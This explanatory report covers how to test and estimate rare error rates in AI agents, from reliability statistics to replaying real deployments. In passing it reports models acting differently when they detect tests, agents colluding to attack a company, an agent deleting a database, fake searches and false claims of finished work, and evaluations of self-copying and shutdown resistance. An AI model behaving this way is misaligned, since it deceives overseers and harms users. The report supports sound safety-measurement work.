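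Limits based on tolerable harm can be much easier to verify. The company that accepts ten harms in a billion actions a year needs 240,000 error-free irreversible actions to show that it meets its limit of one error in 80,000. If it tests on ordinary tasks, in which 0.8% of actions are irreversible, it will need about 30 million actions in total. It could avoid most of these by starting each test just before a payment or deletion, but the tests would then miss errors caused by misunderstandings the agent might have developed earlier in the task.

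### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli added that cost rarely allowed testing more than ten copies.

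Copies of an AI agent are much cheaper, and Butler and Finelli allow an exception that seems to fit agents. If a system receives few inputs in use and engineers can test each input quickly, they can verify even extreme reliability. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with the same one-in-a-billion limit would need 1.3 years of testing if it received one input a day, compared with 1.1 million years at ten inputs a second. A programmer's agent that takes 40 actions a day is closer to the first case. A fleet that takes ten million actions a day handles about 116 a second, more than a flight computer. Engineers may therefore be able to show that one customer will probably never see an error, but not be able to show this for all customers together.

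Developers usually repair the errors they find, so they might hope to predict later reliability by extrapolating from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required reliability. Finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

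Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. In one military-style command and control system, the average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini still consider aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours reasonable for a large fleet, even if nobody can verify it beforehand.

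The safety standard IEC 61508 contains the same tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest safety level, SIL 4, while another states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the rule of three to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. This is the shortest possible test, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which the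 cars would cause about 96 deaths. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles, almost the shorter distance, but as a taxi service, with the public already exposed to the risk. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025) quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who calls the RAND paper dated and says that later work has explored the limits of such calculations. For example, a death rate averaged over all roads can hide a situation that a car handles badly.

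### Evidence from before the test

An operator usually knows something about an agent before testing it. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate, and then updates the prior with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first work out what happens without any useful prior knowledge. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance that an agent with n clean actions completes another m without an error is

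n / (n + m)

After n clean actions, the chance of another n is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another 10n is 9%. For a 95% chance of N clean actions, the agent must already have completed 19N without an error. The rule of three gives a higher figure, 58N, because it assumes an error rate near the top of the plausible range, whereas this calculation averages over all possible rates.

A strong prior shortens the test, but the operator has to justify that prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want a system that has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand. Before the test, they would practically have to believe already that the system meets this requirement. A developer's good record provides only limited support. If all five of its previous agents met the requirement and nothing else is known, the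 probability that the next one will is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, since a new product is never quite like the old ones.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of using prior evidence without claiming more than the operator knows. Suppose an operator can defend a probability θ that the agent's error rate is zero, or too low to matter at the planned volume, but has no idea what the rate is otherwise. The method then assumes the least favourable possibility. If the agent does make errors and has a chance x of getting through n actions without one, the chance that the next n are also clean is

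[θ + (1 − θ)x²] / [θ + (1 − θ)x]

Suppose an agent makes errors independently at a fixed rate, and that before testing we assign probability θ to that rate being zero. If the agent passes a test without error, the probability that it completes the same number of actions again without error is at least 2√θ/(1 + √θ). The worst case is an intermediate error rate, because an agent with a high rate would almost certainly have failed the test and one with a very low rate would do little damage later. A similar calculation gives the minimum for ten times as many actions.

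| Prior probability that errors are negligible (θ) | Chance that the next n actions are clean, at least | Chance that the next 10n are clean, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Most of the confidence comes from the prior. Before any testing, an operator who is 90% sure that errors are negligible can be 90% sure that any number of actions will be error-free. A test with no errors raises that probability to 97% for as many further actions as were tested, but only to 93% for ten times as many.

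A 99% prior may be defensible where software blocks an action such as issuing a refund, because an operator can inspect the block and confirm that the agent has no other way to issue one. Such confidence is much harder to justify for an agent that can issue refunds and must judge which ones are right.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Someone also has to decide whether each of the 3 million test actions was right. Butler and Finelli noted that judging an output often takes longer than producing it. At one minute per action, human review would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one person, so a company will probably use another AI model to grade the actions.

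Suppose the grader catches every real error but also flags one correct action in a thousand. If the agent gets one action in a million wrong, the grader will flag about 3,003 of 3 million actions, of which three are real errors. The agent will appear a thousand times less reliable than it is.

Subtracting the expected number of false alarms wouldn't reveal the three real errors, because even if the company knew the grader's false-alarm rate exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by about 55 from one test to the next. People can review the 3,000 flagged actions instead, which would take about 250 hours at five minutes each. But if they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, the final count will still include about 30 of them.

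Missed errors are more dangerous because they make a bad agent appear error-free. If the grader misses a share m of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate after a test with no recorded errors rises from 3/n to 3/[(1 − m)n]. A grader that misses half the errors therefore doubles the number of trials needed for the same bound. The company can estimate m by planting errors, but models often make the same mistakes as one another, so a grader that catches every planted error may still miss the ones the agent actually makes. In that case, a longer test only adds misleading evidence that the agent is reliable.

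### What tests of one agent at a time miss

Even with enough trials and a perfect grader, a clean record covers only the kind of use the test represented. Suppose one test case in a thousand is a refund in a foreign currency. A test of 3 million refunds then includes only 3,000 foreign ones, enough to show that the agent gets fewer than one in a thousand of those wrong. If foreign refunds later grow to a tenth of the work, the overall error rate could be nearly one in 10,000 without contradicting the clean test. Littlewood and Strigini write that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to predict it at one site from tests at another.

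A failure-free record also applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. Bensalem and colleagues concede that an operator who replaces the underlying model can keep their three layers of checks but must measure the layers' failure rates again. Even a small repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the corrected system for a long time without a failure.

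A model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, perhaps because all the customers have made-up names and no payment arrives. More trials of the same kind won't reveal this. Tests based on real work are harder to recognise as tests, but there are fewer of them. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour used about 54,000 internal tasks, and even zero failures in that many would show only that the failure rate was below one in 18,000.

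Agents can also interfere with one another. For example, one agent might move a customer's old invoices into a temporary folder while reorganising them, and another might delete temporary folders to free up space. Each would pass any number of tests on its own, but together they would lose the invoices. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident describes agents that were supposed to work in isolation but communicated and cooperated in attacking a real company. Bensalem and colleagues limit their safety framework to single agents partly because an agent can form a false belief from other agents' messages even when no single message is obviously malicious.

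A short test would also probably miss a rare bad day like fleet B's, however many actions it included.

### Testing a dangerous task in steps

Developers also test whether an agent can do things they hope it can't, such as setting up its own servers and copying itself onto them. In these tests, the agent's success is the harmful event. Because complete successes are rare, evaluators often divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a record with no successes proves about a later series of B attempts. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt.

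The answer depends on what a failure erases. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all k milestones in a row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that its chance of finishing is at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where p₁ to pₖ are its chances at the individual milestones. The first factor is the number of places in the series where an unbroken run of k successes could begin. If the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere in the series, so the first factor becomes the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B. With four milestones, a 1% chance at each and 100 attempts, the limit is about one in a million if failures erase everything and 3.9% if they erase nothing.

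The number of trials needed differs even more. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many clean trials would show, at 97.5% confidence, that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts. The answer is about 1,200 if each failure erases all progress and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. The first number is so small because the probabilities of passing the four milestones multiply. If each is about 0.3%, the chance of passing all four in a row is one in ten billion. Showing this by running the whole task would take about 37 billion clean trials. They also prove that no valid test can do substantially better when the risk is very small and the series of attempts is long.

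These savings rest on assumptions that the test doesn't check. The agent must have no shortcut past a milestone, and its chance of passing one in real use must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The second assumption can fail if a single cause gets the agent past several milestones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has learned a trick that gets it past every milestone. The chance of passing two milestones is then 1%, but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.01%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone-based estimates can be too low. Their count also leaves out the work of preparing the starting states.

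They applied the method to a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Under the same assumptions, those 40 failures imply that the risk stays within 1% for at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Agents that save files and notes as they work may well be closer to the second case.

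### Finding a guaranteed minimum

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the error rate but doesn't show whether the rate is zero. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt.

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible answers form a tree, and the probability of any answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The method searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, because the search may miss some branches. The search relies on patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. If these patterns are a poor guide, the lower bound will be less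 useful but still correct.

In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with openly available weights, the method found that at least six in ten million answers to one prompt would be harmful. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers and could show only that the probability was between zero and 4.9%. The researchers used a crude definition of harmful, counting any answer that contained one of three listed terms.

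Each experiment took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor, so the method needs little compute, but the researchers tried it only on small models. It requires access to the model's token probabilities and covers one prompt at a time. It can prove that a model is too dangerous for a given use, but a lower bound near zero may only mean that the search didn't find the harmful answers.

### Staged release as a test

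The quickest way to observe a rare error is to let many people use the agent. If an error occurs once in a million actions, a team that runs 1,000 tests a day would wait nearly three years on average to see it. A fleet that takes ten million actions a day would produce the error in about two and a half hours on average, but it would affect a customer.

Companies therefore often release an agent to a few users first and expand if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an agent completes a million irreversible actions without an error in its first month, and the company plans ten million for the second. The upper bound on the error rate is three in a million, so the second month could bring up to 30 errors on average. If a check catches 90% of them, up to three cause harm. These limits are the same for any tenfold expansion after an error-free period, because the bound on the error rate falls in proportion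 to the number of actions already completed. If the company doubled the monthly volume instead, the second month could bring up to six errors on average, of which up to 0.6 would cause harm.

The company can reduce these numbers by stopping at the first error, even if the check catches it. The first error has a 90% chance of harming nobody, so the expected number of harms before the company stops is about 0.1 rather than three. This works only if somebody reviews caught errors promptly. At 30 errors a month, a week's delay would add about seven errors and 0.7 harms on average.

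Whether three possible harms are acceptable depends on what they are. If each costs $1,000 and the company pays, the harms from the expansion would cost it at most about $3,000 on average, which may be less than the price of a test that large. If nobody can repair the damage, the company should probably expand more slowly.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have studied mathematically how past safe operation can justify expansion, a process they call bootstrapping confidence. In the conservative Bayesian table, if a company is 90% sure that errors are negligible and its first stage is error-free, it has at least a 93% chance of completing another stage ten times as large without an error. If the company starts with no defensible confidence, the guaranteed minimum is zero, however long the first stage was. A company therefore needs a good case for safety before early operation can strengthen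 it.

The argument also requires the agent and its work to stay the same between stages. Early users may be more experienced than later ones or give the agent simpler tasks, and developers often replace their models. A fleet that takes ten million actions a day would complete about 900 million in three months, which without an error would show an error rate below one in 300 million. If the developer then replaced the model and gave the new one 1% of the work at first, the new model would need 30 days without an error to show a rate below one in a million.

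## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

If a company runs 100,000 tests and sees no wrong payments, the rule of three shows only that the error rate is probably below three in 100,000. The true rate could be close to that or a thousand times lower, which is a big difference for a fleet that takes ten million actions a day. Researchers can estimate the rate without running millions of tests by using information that a count of failures leaves out, such as how close each successful test came to failing, which inputs cause failures, how training changed the model, or what users actually ask for. Each method relies on an assumption that could fail, so it helps to know how far its estimates have been from direct counts.

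### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request harmlessly 999 times and harmfully the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, defines a request's elicitation probability as the probability that the request produces a particular behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one specific sentence, researchers can calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise they sample many answers and estimate it from the share that show the behaviour.

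Much of the risk usually comes from a few requests with high elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts how risky the worst request will be when the model receives many more of them:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
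4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one request in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −5 to −4, a factor of 0.8, and the forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase will multiply it by 0.8 again.

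| Requests | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.2 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.56 | 1 in 360 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 1 in 110 |

Someone who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests would almost certainly see no failure.

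The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. The line follows if the distribution of the largest score approaches one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting this shape, but the main evidence for the method comes from its forecasts.

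To test it, they took a version of Claude trained to comply with all requests and had it write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They then used small samples of queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

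Across all the combinations of sample sizes tested, only 72% of forecasts missed by less than tenfold, and the average error was about 50-fold (1.7 orders of magnitude). For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. The study doesn't report its worst single error, but the worst average for any combination of sizes was about 180-fold, for forecasts from 100 requests to 60,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

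These forecasts estimated how likely the model was to produce one specific sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In some cases, no request in the test set drew out that information more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The method predicted 75% of these cases.

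Another experiment tested something closer to accidental misbehaviour by agents. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model questions with two possible answers. In one answer, the model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by an average of five percentage points. When no instructions in the test set pushed the probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points. Forecasts of how many instructions would push the probability above 50% were off by a factor of about 11. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two written answers may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

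For a fleet of agents, the chance that at least one request leads to a failure may matter more than the risk from the riskiest single request. That chance can be high even if each request is unlikely to cause a failure. Forecasts of it from 1,000 test requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The study tested Claude 3 and 3.5 models from 2024, and nobody appears to have published the same test on current models. The forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude. Because each line is fitted to only ten points, a different sample of test requests can change it noticeably. The method also assumes that users will keep sending the same kinds of request, so it can't account for a new tool that changes how people use the agent, or an attacker who adapts to the agent's answers.

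### Searching for inputs that fail

Measuring an average error rate by plain sampling takes more tests than showing that it is below a limit. If the true error rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured in n tests is about √(p/n). Kim and colleagues give the example of measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. That takes 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)², or ten million, tests, which would produce about 100 errors, give or take ten. By comparison, 300,000 tests without an error would be enough to show that the rate is below one in 100,000.

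A tester who knows where the failures are can estimate a low error rate with far fewer tests. Suppose a refund agent handles 100 currencies equally often. It gets 1% of refunds in Icelandic krónur wrong and none in the others, so its overall error rate is one in 10,000. In 10,000 random tests we would expect one error, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably. If half the tests use krónur, we would expect 50. Krónur come up 50 times as often in these tests as in real use, so we count each error as a fiftieth, and the estimate is again one in 10,000.

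In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more likely and weights each failure by P/Q, where P is the input's probability in real use and Q is its probability in the test.

Testers usually don't know which inputs will fail. Kim and colleagues search for them with the cross-entropy method. Their maths problems are templates with slots for names and numbers, and at first every value in a slot is equally likely. The program draws a batch of variants, gives them to the model and checks which values appear in the failures. It then makes those values more likely and draws another batch. After ten rounds, it mixes the resulting distribution with 10% to 50% of the original one, so that no variant is impossible to draw.

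The search works because the failures cluster strongly. The fraction 2/7 accounted for about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors on one problem, and Kim and colleagues found similar weak spots in the other models. On another problem, 81% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when an area was 35, and it repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43. On a third, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors occurred when a ratio included one cup of water, which it tended to convert needlessly into teaspoons.

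Gemini's trouble with the number 35 produced the largest saving, 156 times fewer tests than plain sampling for an equally precise estimate. That saving was exceptional. Most were more than twofold, but some were close to zero. The 156-fold saving was also for a majority vote among 16 answers to each question. On the same problem, the saving was about threefold with eight answers and negligible with four. Voting filters out random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes consistently, which are easier to find. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well for single answers, so the savings may be smaller for an agent that acts on its first answer.

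The researchers checked their estimates against reference rates from a billion simulated tests that reused stored answers. In the results they report, the 99% confidence intervals contained the reference rate in 98% to 100% of repetitions. They left out settings where coverage was lower and don't give the size of the worst miss.

The main danger is that the search misses a group of failures. If only 10% of the final tests come from the original distribution, those failures turn up a tenth as often as in plain sampling, and each one counts ten times as much. Over many tests the estimate is still right on average, but a short run of tests would probably include none of these failures, making the model look too reliable.

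None of the measured failure rates that Kim and colleagues quote is close to one in 100,000, the rate that corresponds to five nines (99.999%) reliability. The lowest is 0.0254%, or about one in 3,900, for gpt-oss-20b on one problem. Qwen's rate on the same problem was 2.4 times as high. An ordinary maths test would not show this difference, because both models score above 99.9%. Where Kim and colleagues saw no failures, they could conclude only that the rate was below 5.3 in a million.

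These were arithmetic problems with a single correct answer, and an agent's work is much harder to turn into a template. The tester would have to list what varies between tasks, know how often each variation occurs and check the results automatically. This may be possible for refunds, where the currency, amount and payment method are fields in a database, but it would be much harder for debugging. Where the method works, developers can also use it to find what to fix. If gpt-oss-20b stopped making mistakes with 2/7, its error rate on that problem would fall about 5.6-fold, or by three quarters of a nine.

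### Amplifying a failure and scaling back

When developers train a model to avoid a particular mistake, comparing the model with its earlier version shows how to bring the mistake back. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use this comparison to make a rare mistake common, measure how often it then occurs, and calculate how rare it was before they made it common.

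In their main example, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, has to write code that compares two secret tokens. An ordinary comparison is insecure because the time it takes can reveal information about the secret. Further training taught the model to use a secure function instead. In 2,000 attempts, typically neither the original model nor the retrained one uses the insecure comparison even once, so a test of that size can't show whether the training helped.

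The first step is to amplify the mistake. Each time the model is about to write a token, the method compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to every option, and moves the original version further away from the retrained one:

log p_α = log p_original + α × (log p_original − log p_retrained) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α is the number of steps away from the original model. The formula gives the original model at α = 0 and the retrained one at α = −1. Suppose the odds of the insecure option are 1 to 1,000 in the original model and 1 to 10,000 in the retrained one. Each step of amplification then multiplies the odds by ten, so the odds are even after three steps.

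The second step is to decide how far to amplify. Failures have to be common enough to count, but the calculation only works while the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a straight line, which it stops doing as the rate gets close to 100%. Reichherzer and colleagues find a suitable level without judging any answers. They sample 128 answers at each of several levels and measure how far the amplified model's probabilities have moved from the original's. They use this distance to estimate the shape of the failure curve, then choose the upper end of its last straight stretch. In the example, this was 4.5 steps from the original model.

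The third step is to estimate the original rate. At the chosen amplification level, a program checked 1,024 new answers and found 124 failures, a rate of 12%. The token probabilities of the failed answers show how quickly each would become less likely as amplification is reduced. Averaging these declines gives the slope of the line used to extrapolate to the unamplified models. If the failure rate fell, say, 4.5-fold per step, the original model would fail about once in 7,000 answers and the retrained one about once in 32,000.

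Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts from separate samples, and 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. In a related comparison of 49 targets, direct sampling with the same 1,024 checked answers per target would have found no failures for 30 of them.

The worst estimation errors listed came from tests in which the model wrote a complete function. One estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. In the first case, the model had to convert a file without running any malicious code hidden in it. Training had taught it to load the file with a safe function. In the direct count, eight of 100,000 answers failed. All eight used the safe function but mishandled the error that a malicious file caused. Amplification rarely reproduced these failures because it reverses what training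 changed, and training hadn't targeted this kind of failure.

Importance sampling with the same amplified answers can produce much larger errors in such cases. For one task, it gave a rate about 77 times too low because the amplified answers included none of the programs that accounted for the real failures. It worked well on short expressions, where each mistake took only one form.

The comparison covers only mistakes that direct sampling had found at least five times, so it provides little evidence about rarer mistakes, for which the method would be most useful. The method needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which developers have but their customers often don't. It works only for mistakes that a training run made rarer. So far, Reichherzer and colleagues have tested it only on short pieces of code by one small model, with a fixed prompt for each task. To estimate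 a fleet's error rate, an operator would have to cover the whole range of the fleet's work.

### Replaying real use

The most direct way to make tests cover the range of real work is to build them from past use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an existing model, cutting each one off after a user message and having a new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that show each kind is the forecast rate for the new model. After release, the company can compare the forecast with the rate in real conversations.

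*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The conversations came from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

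| Behaviour | Previous model, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claiming to have done work it hadn't done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
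| Claiming to be working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Few companies publish error rates from ordinary use in this much detail. GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have done the work in about one of every 390 replies, which is 2.6 nines of reliability. But these rates are per chat reply, and the model that checks the replies can make mistakes.

For disallowed content, such as hate speech or sexual material, the researchers compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused problems in the past. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the usual tests did so in seven. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction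 of large changes 84% of the time.

The simulation predicted the rates themselves less well. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, but for GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would not change from the previous model was about as accurate overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change that much.

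Williams and colleagues published their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised the forecasts after the release, once they had improved the simulation but before they looked at the results. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair, although the final forecasts weren't available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

The worst error was a 21-fold underestimate for the fake searches, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and a measured rate of 35.2. A company relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, when it had actually tripled. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues calculate that without these differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

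Replayed conversations have the advantage that a model can hardly tell them from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would therefore be less likely to behave well in a replay than in a conventional test.

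OpenAI says it doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The threshold is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour, which nobody has instructed the checking model to look for. With about 700,000 conversations after GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could be confident of noticing only those that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that their audit detects any new behaviour that appears ten times or more. The main evidence for that assumption is one retrospective success, in which the audit detected the fake searches in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced them.

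### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because an untested agent with real tools might delete a database. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this by having GPT-5.5 repeat about 120,000 coding runs that OpenAI employees had done with GPT-5.4.

To make the responses realistic, the simulating model could look at the original run, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool calls, and had read-only access to network services. Another model was then shown pairs of real and simulated runs and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run in only 11.6% of pairs when the simulating model had none of these aids, and in 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of them. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs in the simulation, its rates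 of misbehaviour were roughly the same as in real use.

Even a convincing simulation can get an unusual detail wrong, and some of the worst errors depend on such details. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token with wider permissions than the company's founder knew about. A model simulating the cloud provider could plausibly have replied that the token didn't allow deletions, and the test would then have recorded a failed command instead of a lost database.

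### Public conversations

Researchers outside the AI companies can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which users of a free chat service agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in OpenAI's own data.

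About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Estimates from recent private data were more accurate. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was 1.75-fold with OpenAI's data and 2.4-fold with WildChat.

WildChat contains very little agent work, and it predicted behaviours involving tools and longer tasks much less accurately than other behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such behaviours as for the rest. This multiple is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for misaligned behaviours in general, since the six make up most of that group. A second statistical measure also showed significantly worse predictions for the six, so the weakness is probably real even if the multiple isn't reliable. No comparable public collection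 of agent runs appears to have been checked against private data.

### The rates that large fleets need

The table compares the lowest rates at which researchers have checked each method against a reference measurement.

| Method | Lowest rate checked | Unit | Worst reported error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extrapolating from the riskiest requests | About 1 in 90,000 | Request | 180-fold, as the average for one combination of sample sizes |
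| Searching for inputs that fail | About 1 in 3,900 | Majority vote on a maths question | Not given |
| Amplifying a failure | A few in 100,000 | Answer to one prompt | 8 times too low |
| Replaying real use | About 1 in 45,000, in the GPT-5.4 forecast | Chat reply | 21 times too low |

The company that accepts ten harms in a billion actions a year can allow one error in 80,000 irreversible actions. That rate is within the range researchers have checked, at least for short answers and single requests. If the company takes ten million actions a day, the limit is one in 292,000, about three times lower than any rate in the table. At that volume, averaging at most one error of any kind per day would require a rate of one in ten million, about a hundred times lower than any in the table.

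Even the first target, a limit of one error in 80,000, is hard to check because it applies only to irreversible actions. If every message led to one action and 0.8% of actions were irreversible, 200,000 replayed messages would include only 1,600 irreversible actions. A single error among them would give a measured rate of one in 1,600, 50 times the limit. Measuring a rate of one in 80,000 to within about 10% by direct counting would require eight million irreversible actions, as many as the company's fleet takes in a year.

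Combining replay with extrapolation could help. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling. An operator could replay mainly the tasks in which an agent made a payment or deleted something. It could also measure elicitation probabilities in 100,000 replayed requests and extrapolate to 100 million, a thousand times as many. At one action per request, that would cover ten days for a fleet that takes ten million actions a day. Jones and colleagues expect their forecasting method to work at such volumes, but they haven't tested it there, and they found that longer forecasts tended to be less accurate. They count a forecast as good if it is off by less than a factor of ten, but for this fleet that could be the difference between one error a day and nine.

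An operator can at least check the forecast during a staged release. If it predicts one error per million actions and the first million contain five, the forecast is almost certainly too low, because independent errors at the predicted rate would produce five or more only about 0.4% of the time.
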